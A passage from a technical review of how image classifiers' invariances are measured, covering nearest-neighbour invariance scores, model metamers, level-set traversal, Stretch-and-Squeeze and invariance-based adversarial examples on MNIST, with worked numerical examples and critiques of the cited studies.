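The test uses only the order of the distances, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee a constant label. If A's copies map to −1, 1 and 2 and B's to 50, 51 and 52, the score is 100%, but a decision boundary at 0 gives one copy of A a different label from the other two. The same happened on CIFAR-10 texture, where the network with the squared ℓ2 penalty scored 100% but its worst-case accuracy was 2.6 points below its clean accuracy. The network therefore classified at least 2.6% of the test images correctly when clean but incorrectly under some filter.

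The score also depends on which other images are in the test. Suppose the class in the first example has a third image, C, with copies at 0.5, 4.5 and 8.5. The average score of A's and B's copies then falls from 11/18 to 9/18, although their outputs have not changed. Testing 1,000 images per class instead of 50 would probably lower most scores for the same reason.

Some of those other images may look like the altered copies. People write the digit 1 at different slants, so an upright 1 rotated by 15 degrees can look almost the same as another person's unrotated 1. A good classifier should give the two nearly the same output, but the test counts them as different images. When Wang and colleagues checked their closeness assumption on a set in which half the digits were 15-degree rotations of the other half, the share that met it fell from 99.9% to 71.1%, even for the network trained with the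 penalty.

Scores for different sets of transformations aren't comparable either. Almost any network would score highly on a set with rotations of 0, 1 and 2 degrees, while the contrast set requires the network to match a digit with its dim negative. Networks can also group images by transformation. The MNIST baseline scored 20.6% on rotation, slightly below the 21.3% expected by chance with 50 images per class. Digits rotated by the same angle probably ended up near each other, which would leave fewer places among the nearest neighbours for copies of the same digit.

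If a network gives every image the same output, all distances are zero and the choice of neighbours depends on how the software breaks ties. In the 2020 version, this seems to have happened to the network trained with the KL penalty on MNIST texture. Its accuracy was 9.8% on clean images and on every kind of altered image. This is the share of zeros in the MNIST test set, so the network evidently labelled every digit 0. Its rate of invariance was therefore 100%, but its nearest-neighbour score was only 28%, compared with 92% for the baseline.

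The 2022 results probably include the same kind of failure. The KL penalty's average score of 76.0% on MNIST texture is what one run at 28% and two at 100% would give, and its accuracy varied greatly between seeds.

### How much invariance a classifier needs

A model's output can change without changing the predicted label. For example, if the two most probable labels have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the prediction can't change until the ℓ1 distance between the old and new outputs reaches 0.85. Whether the label changes doesn't depend on where the copies lie relative to other images of the same class.

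An ideal classifier might even give every picture of a dog exactly the same output, since it only has to recognise dogs. The nearest-neighbour test would then have only ties to compare. To score well on the test, a network has to preserve information about which dog is in the picture. This information is useful for finding other photographs of the same dog but unnecessary for labelling. Similarly, the most accurate of the three networks whose features Waseda and colleagues compared had the least invariant features.

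Wang and colleagues make a better case for invariance with transformations that the networks had not seen in training, such as anticlockwise rotations. Adding the penalty to a given kind of augmentation improved average accuracy on these transformations in 10 of 12 comparisons. But the invariance score predicted this accuracy poorly. On MNIST contrast, worst-case augmentation with the penalty had an invariance score of 87.9% and an accuracy of 48.4% on the unseen transformations, while plain vertex augmentation had a lower invariance score (41.5%) but a higher accuracy (60.4%).

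A weaker penalty can allow the outputs to differ. *Robustness through Loss Consistency Regularization* proposes DAIR, which compares only the losses on the original and altered examples. For example, if the first class is correct, the outputs (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3) have the same cross-entropy loss, although their ℓ1 distance is 0.6. DAIR also works when an alteration changes the correct answer, as when a new name in a dialogue changes what the system should record.

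*Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* gives a different reason for using consistency penalties. In its analysis of linear regression, later extended to non-linear models, training with such a penalty uses data more efficiently than only adding the altered examples to the training set. This advantage doesn't depend on a high nearest-neighbour score.

Wang and colleagues released their training method as the PyPI package *AlignReg*, but they share the scripts to reproduce the paper's results only on request. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the invariance scores or applied the test to networks with ℓ∞ adversarial training. Testing such networks would take little compute, since the test needs no gradients or retraining, and the original scores apparently came from only 500 images.

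## Synthetic images that leave the model's response unchanged

The nearest-neighbour test uses a few transformations chosen in advance, so it can reveal only invariances to those transformations. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead synthesised images that produce nearly the same activations in a network as a photograph does, and then had people classify them. If a network is invariant only to differences that people ignore, an image whose activations match those of a bear photograph should still look like a bear to people.

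In vision science, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same, such as two mixtures of light that people see as the same yellow. A model metamer is an image optimised from noise until it produces the same activations at a chosen layer of the model as a natural image.

### Making and checking a metamer

The search starts from random pixel values with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The network's parameters stay fixed, and gradient descent changes the pixels to reduce

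‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A lists the photograph's activations at the chosen layer and A′ lists those of the synthetic image. With only two activations, A = (3, 4) and A′ = (3, 3) would give a mismatch of 1/5. Feather and colleagues ran 24,000 steps per image and halved the maximum step length every 3,000 steps.

Feather and colleagues had to change the gradient to make the search work. Many layers end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and has a gradient of zero for those values. Noise leaves many of these units at zero, so the gradient can't guide the search toward activating them. They therefore used a gradient of 1 for every value, but only at the matched layer.

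If two images produce closely matching responses at one layer, they also do so at every later layer and receive the same predicted label, because the later layers get no other information about the images. Earlier layers can still respond differently to the two images, but the later layers cannot recover any differences the network has discarded by that point.

A metamer's activations never match the photograph's exactly, so each metamer had to pass two checks before anyone saw it. First, its activations had to match the photograph's more closely than those of any of a million random pairs of training images matched each other, on two correlation measures and a signal-to-noise ratio. Second, the network had to give the metamer and the photograph the same label out of 16 everyday categories, such as bear, chair and truck.

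The human task used the same 16 categories, with 25 photographs of each. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300, and clicked one of 16 icons. Each person saw only one version of each of the 400 images, so nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering its original. About 20 people took part in each experiment.

### What people recognised

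Random guessing is correct 6.25% of the time in this task, and people in an earlier laboratory version classified 88.8% of natural photographs correctly. For most networks, people could fully recognise metamers from the early layers, largely because these still resembled the original photograph. Human recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last layers of all ten standard networks, although the networks classified these metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and the participants' wrong answers showed no reliable pattern.

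Four networks trained without labels had similar results, as did two trained on images with altered textures, which make a network rely more on shape. So neither training on labels nor reliance on texture explains the results.

Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained networks, three versions of ResNet-50 and two of AlexNet. The ResNet-50 versions were trained against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 3, or ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 or 8/255. People recognised the metamers of all five networks significantly more often than those of their standard counterparts. The effect was large in every comparison, with a partial η² (the variance due to a factor divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance) above 0.85. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect, so the benefit depends on searching for harmful perturbations.

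Metamers from the late layers of the adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. The 16-way choice also makes them seem clearer than they are. Someone who can tell only that an image shows an animal can guess among five categories and be right about 20% of the time, three times chance.

The metamers of adversarially trained networks look less noisy than those of standard networks, but smoothness alone does not explain why people recognise them more often. Feather and colleagues added a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels when generating metamers for a standard AlexNet. People recognised these more often than metamers generated without the penalty, but less often than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet.

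### Equal robustness with different invariances

If robustness itself made metamers recognisable, the most robust networks should have the most recognisable metamers. Across 26 visual networks, the rank correlation between robustness and the recognisability of final-layer metamers was 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained networks differed from the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks from *RobustBench*, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099).

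Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes metamers clearer through something other than the robustness it produces. The second correlation only weakly supports this. With 25 networks, a measured value of 0.31 is compatible with true correlations from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship could easily exist.

A comparison of two modified AlexNets is better evidence that attack-based scores can miss differences in what models are invariant to. LowpassAlexNet filters out fine detail before subsampling, to reduce aliasing. VOneAlexNet starts with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex and adds noise to their responses during training. The two were about equally robust to adversarial perturbations, and both were more robust than a standard AlexNet. But people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's, mainly those from intermediate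 layers.

Neither adversarial robustness nor success on the metamer test implies the other. To be adversarially robust, a network must give a photograph's label to every image that people can't distinguish from the photograph. A network passes the metamer test only if people give that label to every image that produces the same response as the photograph in the network's chosen layer. An adversarially robust network can therefore still respond to patterns of noise in that layer as it does to a photograph of a bear.

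Robustness to corruptions didn't predict recognisability either. The correlation with performance on ImageNet-C was −0.16 and not significant.

### Showing one network's metamers to another

Standard networks mostly did not share each other's invariances. Feather and colleagues found that other networks generally misclassified metamers generated from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Other networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often. Across 219 combinations of network and layer, people recognised the same metamers that other networks did.

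Feather and colleagues infer that standard networks have many idiosyncratic invariances, which come from the particular network rather than from the task, and that adversarial training removes some of them. If adversarial training had added new ones instead, other networks should have recognised the metamers less accurately. People might have idiosyncratic invariances too, but nobody can generate human metamers this way, because that would require access to all the relevant activity in a brain.

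If the unrecognisable part of a metamer is specific to one network, matching several networks at once should suppress it. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by optimising a single image against each network in a group in turn, ten steps at a time. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth. The groups were four standard convolutional networks, three robust convolutional networks, four standard transformers and four robust transformers. For comparison, they also optimised images against one standard convolutional network and one standard transformer individually.

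At 20% depth, every group and both single networks produced recognisable metamers. At 80%, the single networks' metamers were unrecognisable, while those from both convolutional groups were natural-looking and recognisable. Metamers from standard transformers were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. The results for robust transformers are less clear. Lukas and colleagues describe the late metamers of robust groups in general as recognisable, but report elsewhere that those of robust transformers looked natural and scored low on recognisability. Classifiers gave that score, so the first description may refer to how the images look to a person.

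The results support the idea of idiosyncratic invariances, but part of the improvement could also have a simpler explanation. Matching four networks fixes many more activations than matching one, so the synthetic image can differ less from the original photograph. The main comparison also doesn't include a single robust network, so it can't separate the effect of using a group of networks from the effect of robust training.

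### What a matched layer fixes and a label does not

Matching an image's activations at a layer is a much stricter requirement than keeping its label. For example, suppose an image has three pixels, a, b and c, and a network's hidden layer has two units, with values a and b + c. The score is the first unit minus the second, and a positive score means label A.

| Image (a, b, c) | Hidden layer | Score | Unchanged from the first image |
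|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.4 | – |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.0) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.4 | Layer, score and label |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 | Score and label |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | Label only |

Only the second image is a metamer of the first at the hidden layer. An image stays a metamer if it changes in just one direction, which moves brightness between b and c. It can change in two independent directions and keep the same score, and it can change slightly in all three and keep the same label, as long as the score stays positive.

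Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* that if an input has d values and small changes to it can move a layer's activations in r independent directions, then d − r input directions leave the activations almost unchanged. They studied networks that process graphs, but the result follows from linear algebra and also applies to images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at least 148,480 directions would leave the activations of a 2,048-unit layer almost unchanged.

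A metamer that people can't recognise is a problem at any layer, because no later layer can recover the difference between it and the photograph. A change in a network's internal response isn't a fault in itself, as with the nearest-neighbour test.

### Walking towards another class at constant confidence

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) introduces Level Set Traversal, an algorithm that changes an image while keeping only one output value nearly constant, the network's confidence in the starting image's label. A level set contains all images for which the network has the same confidence in a given label. The algorithm starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image of another class, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the confidence in "goose" high.

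The straight route towards the target would normally lower that confidence, so the algorithm removes the part of each step that affects it. If x is the current image, t the target and g the gradient of the loss for the source label, the step is

x_new = x + η · ( Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²) · g ) + s, where Δ = t − x.

The fraction g·Δ/‖g‖² measures how much of the move towards the target lies along the gradient. Subtracting that part leaves a move perpendicular to the gradient, so the confidence stays constant to a first approximation. The factor η sets the length of the move. The level set usually curves, so a finite step can still leave it. The small correction s therefore moves against the gradient to raise the confidence again, changing no pixel value by more than a fixed limit. The algorithm stops if the confidence falls too far below its value for the source image.

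The two-pixel classifier introduced at the start, with weights (1, −2), gives an example. The source (0.6, 0.1) has a score of 0.4, and the target is its mirror image, (0.1, 0.6). The direct move is (−0.5, 0.5). Removing the part along the weights leaves (−0.2, −0.1), which leads to (0.4, 0.0), where the score is still 0.4. The walk can get no closer to the target, and it ends far from it because there are only two pixels.

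The remaining distance can become tiny when there are more pixels. For the earlier linear classifier, which has 3,072 weights of 1 or −1, a target that scores 30 points lower than the source leaves a difference of 30/3,072, or about 0.01, at each pixel.

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the algorithm on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five random targets each. They used standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The adversarial training used an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The next table shows the average distance between the final images and their targets. LPIPS measures visual difference using a network's features, with lower values for more similar images.

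| Network | Root-mean-square pixel difference | Largest pixel difference | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.219 |

For the standard ResNet-50, the final image is close to an ordinary adversarial example. It looks like a terrier and differs from the terrier photograph by at most 0.046 (about 12/255) at any pixel, but the model labels it "goose". Adversarial training raised the largest difference to 0.746, which puts these images far outside the ℓ∞ ball around the target, but mostly because of a few pixels. The root-mean-square difference was 0.029, so no more than about 230 of the 150,528 values could differ by as much as 0.746. Using image metrics and their own inspection, Balasubramanian and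 colleagues found the final images for both ResNet-50s hard to tell from their targets, while those for the adversarially trained DeiT-S had visible traces of the source.

The new finding is that confidence in the source label stayed high along the whole straight line from the source to the final image. An ordinary targeted attack doesn't produce such a path. When Balasubramanian and colleagues altered a photograph so that the standard ResNet-50 gave it the label of a second photograph, confidence in that label dropped almost to zero between the altered photograph and the second one.

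They also measured confidence throughout the triangle formed by a source image and two of its final images. The last column of the next table is the share of the triangle where confidence was no more than 0.1 below its value at the source.

| Network | Source | Lines, average | Triangle, average | Triangle, within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 51% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 79% |
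| DeiT-S, standard | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 67% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 43% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training worsens excessive invariance. Their ResNet-50 results support this, since the adversarially trained network starts with lower confidence but stays confident over much more of the triangle. For DeiT-S, however, adversarial training reduces the share of the triangle within 0.1 of source confidence from 67% to 43%, and average confidence in the triangle is about 80% of source confidence with either kind of training. They acknowledge that the trend is less apparent for the transformer. They compare only one pair of networks for each architecture, so the conclusion may not hold beyond ResNet-50.

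These images are very far from the source in pixel values, so they don't show whether a small perturbation can change the true label without changing the prediction.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), also keeps a single output nearly constant, but without using gradients. It searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image at one layer (the stretch) while changing a chosen unit's activation at a later layer as little as possible (the squeeze). The chosen unit is usually the one for a label, such as "cup".

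A separate network turns lists of 4,096 numbers into images. An evolutionary algorithm generates a batch of lists and measures how well the resulting images meet both goals. It then builds the next batch from the lists whose images no other image outscores on both goals, and repeats this for up to 500 rounds. Because the method needs only recorded activations, it could in principle also work on neurons in a living brain.

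In the first test, Tausani and colleagues stretched the pixels themselves for 77 label units of a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks. Each reference was a synthetic image that strongly activated the unit. The resulting images had an average ℓ2 distance of 271 from their references, out of a possible 388. Activation fell by an average of 34%. They call this drop minor, but the response was only roughly unchanged.

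The type of change depended on which layer was stretched. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

In the recognition test, the reference images were natural photographs from 12 categories, and 25 people chose among the 12 labels. People recognised the images from the ℓ2-robust network more often than those from a standard ResNet-50 at every depth. But the gap narrowed as the stretched layer got deeper, because recognition fell for the robust network and rose for the standard one. The pattern was the same when robust networks classified the images in place of people, while standard networks' classifications matched people's less consistently.

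The rise for the standard network is compatible with the metamer results, in which recognition falls with depth, because depth means different things in the two tests. A metamer from a deep layer matches the photograph's activations at that layer and can differ freely in its pixels. Stretch-and-Squeeze at a deep layer makes the activations there as different as possible. The closest equivalent to a deep metamer is therefore an image with stretched pixels and a nearly constant label unit, and for the standard network those images were among the hardest to recognise.

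Tausani and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks, using other ℓ∞-robust networks as judges. Recognition stayed high or rose with depth, so they concluded that ℓ∞ training produces more interpretable invariances than ℓ2 training. That conclusion needs a test with people, because the judges had the same kind of training as the tested network and may share invariances that people lack.

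### Dependence on the search

Each of these methods finds only a few of the enormous number of images that would satisfy its conditions, so the results could depend on the search procedure as much as on the network. Feather and colleagues tried other optimisation procedures, which changed how the metamers looked but didn't make those from late layers recognisable. Poor matching is also unlikely to explain why they were unrecognisable, because the correlations between activations were generally close to 1 and the remaining variation in match quality did not predict recognisability.

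The search's starting point matters more. A photograph matches its own activations perfectly, so a search that began there would stop immediately and return a recognisable image. Starting from noise avoids favouring any object category, but probably favours noisy metamers. The basic finding still holds, since a single unrecognisable metamer proves that the network has an invariance people lack. But comparisons between networks are harder to interpret, because the search may be more likely to end at unrecognisable images in one network than in another. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to expect this but can't rule it out.

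Restricting the search can also make the images clearer without changing the network. The smoothness penalty did this for AlexNet, and the image generator in Stretch-and-Squeeze, which was trained on natural images, probably has a similar effect. Recognition rates from different methods are therefore not comparable. The advantage of adversarially trained networks over standard ones is more credible because it appeared both with gradient descent from noise and with an evolutionary search through a generator.

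Even when a network's metamers generated from noise are comparatively recognisable, a targeted search can find images that look like another class but that the network still gives the source image's label. Level Set Traversal starts from a source image and moves towards a target image of another class. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, it reached near-copies of its targets while confidence in the source label stayed high.

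The choice of layer can also change the ranking of networks. Testing only final-layer metamers would have hidden most of LowpassAlexNet's advantage. Good results at an early layer may mean only that the layer has discarded very little information. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would pass the metamer test, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

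## Small perturbations that change the true label

The images that Level Set Traversal finds lie far outside the ℓ∞ ball around their source, so they can't show whether a network is excessively invariant inside the ball. Measured robust accuracy compares the network's prediction on each altered image with the original image's label. If a change within the ball turns a 3 into a 5, a network that still predicts "3" counts as robust, and one that correctly predicts "5" counts as wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made such images for *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* and asked people to label them.

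### Sensitivity-based and invariance-based examples

Let x be an image that a network classifies correctly, and x* an altered version within a distance ε of x. If the network labels the two differently, x* is a sensitivity-based adversarial example. PGD and AutoAttack search for such examples, on the assumption that the oracle label hasn't changed. If the network gives both the same label although the oracle label has changed, x* is an invariance-based adversarial example. The new oracle label has to be another of the classifier's classes, so an image that people can no longer recognise doesn't count.

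*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same study, set no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues added a limit because otherwise any ordinary error would count as an invariance-based example. If a network mistakes an 8 in the test set for a 3, that unaltered 8 would be such an example for every 3 the network gets right.

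A simple classifier can have high ℓ∞ robustness and still have obvious invariance-based examples. Jacobsen and colleagues describe one that rounds every pixel of an MNIST digit to black or white, at a threshold of 0.5, and then passes the result to a network. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so changes of less than 0.5 rarely affect the rounded image. However, an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by drawing the missing strokes in grey, with a value of 0.49. People see a 4, but the rounding erases the new strokes, so the network receives the same 1 as before.

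They also built an artificial task in which a search for one kind of example completely misses the other. Each data point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, which share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3, and the label is the sphere it lies on. The classifier measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the coordinates, and it is almost perfect on random points. An invariance-based attack can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, without changing the prediction. A sensitivity-based attack that keeps a point on the inner sphere always fails, because ignoring coordinates can only reduce the measured distance. On the outer sphere, the sensitivity-based attack succeeds and the invariance-based one fails.

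### Why no choice of ε prevents both

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues attribute the conflict to how distance is measured. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images with the same oracle label than to any image with a different label. The ℓ∞ norm is not aligned, because a photograph of a dog is closer to some photographs of cats than to most other photographs of dogs.

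For the two-pixel images used earlier, suppose the oracle label is A if the left pixel is brighter and B if the right one is. The starting image, x = (0.3, 0.2), therefore has label A.

1. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different oracle label. Lowering the left pixel and raising the right one by slightly more than 0.05 reverses their order, so ε*(x) is about 0.05.
2. Because the norm is misaligned, some image with the same oracle label lies further away than ε*(x). One is (0.9, 0.8), at a distance of 0.6.
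3. Suppose a network is robust around x up to an ε of 0.04, which is below ε*(x). This guarantees nothing about (0.9, 0.8), so the network may label it B. That would be a sensitivity-based error.
4. Suppose instead that the network is robust up to an ε of 0.1. The ball now contains (0.24, 0.26), whose oracle label is B. The network has to label it A, which is an invariance-based error.

An ε above ε*(x) thus forces a mistake, while an ε below it merely fails to rule one out. The larger ε doesn't remove the sensitivity-based errors either, since (0.9, 0.8) is also outside the ball of radius 0.1. (The paper counts ε = ε*(x) among the harmless cases, but a ball of exactly that radius already contains the label-changing image.)

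The value of ε*(x) also differs between images. It is about 0.4 for (0.9, 0.1), eight times as large as for (0.3, 0.2), so a single ε can be too large for one image and needlessly small for another.

Finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance, one could classify every new image correctly by storing one example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance that is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

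This definition of alignment is much stricter than a benchmark needs. A benchmark's labels are valid as long as ε is smaller than ε*(x) for every test image x. The argument therefore proves that ℓ∞ robustness can't guarantee the right answer on every image, but experiments with people are needed to determine whether a particular ε is too large.

### Changing the label of MNIST digits

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. Their attack doesn't use the network under test. For each test digit, it takes training digits with other labels and tries many versions of them, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, sheared by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. It picks the version closest to the test digit, then moves each of the test digit's pixel values towards that version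 by at most ε. The search covers only target labels that had given convincing results, such as 4 or 7 for a 1. With an ε of 0.4, black background can brighten to 0.4 and white strokes can fade to 0.6, so new strokes can become almost as visible as the old ones.

Another version of the attack limits the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm) but lets each one change by any amount. It groups the pixels that differ strongly between the two digits into clusters, because some of these differences don't affect the label. It then tries changing different combinations of clusters, and a generative network scores how much each result looks like the new class. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 random digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

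Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They all agreed on the label for 98 out of 100 unaltered digits. The next table shows how often altering a digit changed the label people gave.

| Limit | Automated images with a new label | Hand-made images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| ℓ0 | 55% | n/a |

An image was supposed to count as changed only if at least 70% of people agreed on the same new label, but the automated figures probably follow a looser rule. In the 2019 version, 48 of the 100 ℓ0 images and 14 of the 100 ℓ∞ images reached 70% agreement, while the table in the same paper gives 55% and 21%. The higher figures may include every image whose most common label was new. The 2020 text reports 55 ℓ0 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus. These add up to 107 rather than 100,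 but replacing 55 with 48 gives the correct total. Perhaps only 14% of the automated ℓ∞ images at ε = 0.3 clearly became another digit.

The hand-made images are better evidence of what the ball contains, because the automated attack misses many label-changing images. Most digits can evidently be changed into another digit at ε = 0.4, but at ε = 0.3 even a person with an image editor managed this for only about a quarter of them.

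### Robust networks keep the old label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested the networks only on the automatically generated images that people had given a new label. The table compares each network's agreement with the new human labels with its standard robust accuracy, which uses the old labels. ABS and Binary-ABS are defences by Schott and colleagues (2019), and Binary-ABS rounds pixels to black or white. The last network in the table was trained with PGD at ε = 0.3.

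| Network | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| PGD training | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

All four networks agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. On the altered digits, the two with the highest robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 never gave the new label. Agreement with people was higher at ε = 0.4 because a larger change is more likely to alter a network's prediction as well as a person's.

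The contrast between 33% and 0% rests on only 21 automated images whose label changed at ε = 0.3, of which the undefended network got seven right. In the 2019 version, it got none right, and its agreement on the ℓ0 images was 54% instead of 80%. The difference is clearer at ε = 0.4, where the undefended network got about 19 of 37 images right and the PGD network got six, although the PGD network was trained for a smaller ε. A disagreement also doesn't always mean that the network predicted the old label, since it could have predicted a third one.

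A series of networks trained with different values of ε gives stronger evidence that robust training is responsible for the excessive invariance. The larger the training ε, the less often the network agreed with people on the ℓ∞ images. Even a network trained at ε = 0.1 did worse than one with no adversarial training, although its measured robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 0%. Training at 0.2 raised this accuracy to only 6%. These networks thus had little robustness to PGD beyond their training ε, yet they were excessively invariant well beyond it. The proof about misaligned distances doesn't predict this, because an ε of 0.1 is presumably too small to change the label of most digits.

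The ℓ0 images gave similar results. The undefended network agreed with people on 80% of the images whose true label had changed, compared with 38% for a defence designed for the ℓ0 norm and 27% for a network trained with PGD against ℓ2 perturbations.

### A valid certificate for the wrong label

Neither stronger attacks nor a proof of robustness can expose this problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one behind TRADES, trained an MNIST network and proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no perturbation within ε = 0.4 would change its correct prediction.

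Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues ran this network on all 100 automated images at ε = 0.4. Its predictions matched the original labels on 96% of them, consistent with its certificate, but matched people's labels on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made images, its predictions matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

A classifier that always repeats the original label would get exactly these scores, because people kept the original label for 63% of the automated images and 12% of the hand-made ones. The network almost never changed its label when people did, so the two percentages depend almost entirely on how often the attack changed the label people gave.

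The certificate and the claim of robust accuracy differ by one assumption. If y is the label of a test digit x, the certificate proves that

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.4.

The proof is sound, but it shows that the network is right throughout the ball only if the oracle label of every x′ is y. People's answers show that this is false for most digits. Where the ball contains a different digit, the certificate guarantees a mistake, because it proves that the network gives this digit the old label. A tighter proof or a larger certified share would only guarantee more such mistakes.

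### Features that are too robust

A network can ignore changes that matter to people and still classify 99% of ordinary digits correctly. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's lack of variety. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so neither the training images nor the test images include digits with faint grey strokes, and misclassifying such digits does not lower clean accuracy.

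Robust training can fit the data if the ε-balls around training images with different labels don't overlap, which means the images must be more than 2ε apart. (The paper's condition is only that they be more than ε apart, but then some images could lie in both balls and would need two labels.) At ε = 0.4, two images with different labels must therefore differ by more than 0.8 in at least one pixel. Almost any two MNIST digits do, since one usually has a white stroke where the other has black background.

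The certified network was also robust on test digits, which fitting the training data alone doesn't explain. The data must therefore contain features that predict the label even under large perturbations but don't define it for people. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call these overly robust features. One candidate is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In handwriting generally, this number is presumably a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly informative and hard to change at ε = 0.4.

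They illustrate the idea with a small model that has two important features. The true class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The feature x₁ equals z/2, and its sign defines the oracle label. The feature x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise. In the world at large, k is big. With k = 100, for example, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time and is practically useless. Collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual examples, which lowers k to 1 + α for some small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the class 95.5% of the time. A small fraction δ of the labels is wrong.

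With δ = 1%, a classifier can use either feature.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy on the dataset | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.99 | Agreement with the oracle in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of x₂ | 94.5% | 94.5% | 0% |

An ε of 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁, which is only 0.5 away from zero, but not that of x₂. Robust accuracy therefore ranks the two classifiers backwards. It penalises the classifier that uses x₁ for following the oracle and rewards the other for relying on an accident of the dataset. (The paper's lower bound for the second classifier is 1 − α/2, or 95%, which leaves out the effect of the wrong labels.)

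The full model also has many weak features. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues claim that the most accurate classifier would use them and so be vulnerable to tiny perturbations, but this doesn't follow from their definition of the data. The labelling errors are unrelated to any feature, so x₁ alone gives the best possible prediction, and no perturbation smaller than 0.5 changes that prediction. The account of overly robust features doesn't depend on this claim.

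The model also predicts less harm than occurred in the MNIST experiments. When ε is below 0.5, the classifier that uses x₁ has the higher robust accuracy, so training should produce a classifier that uses x₁, the right feature, until ε is large enough to change the oracle label. On MNIST, classifiers already agreed with people less often at a training ε of 0.1.

If x₂ is the problem, randomising it in the training data should force a network to use x₁. Position and slant are among the features that shouldn't affect a digit's label, so Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues trained networks against an adversary that slightly rotates and shifts each digit before adding an ℓ∞ perturbation. At each training step, the adversary tried ten random rotations and shifts, ran 40 steps of PGD on each and kept the most harmful result. The rotation trade-off described earlier suggests that this would lower robust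 accuracy, and robustness to both changes did become harder to achieve as ε grew. The loss is partly desirable here, because people would label some of the altered digits differently.

Augmentation made the networks agree with people more often on the invariance-based examples, but those trained with large ε values still agreed less often than the undefended network. Ordinary handwriting varies more than MNIST in many ways besides rotation and shift, so augmentation may have covered too few of the overly robust features.

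### Larger limits on CIFAR-10

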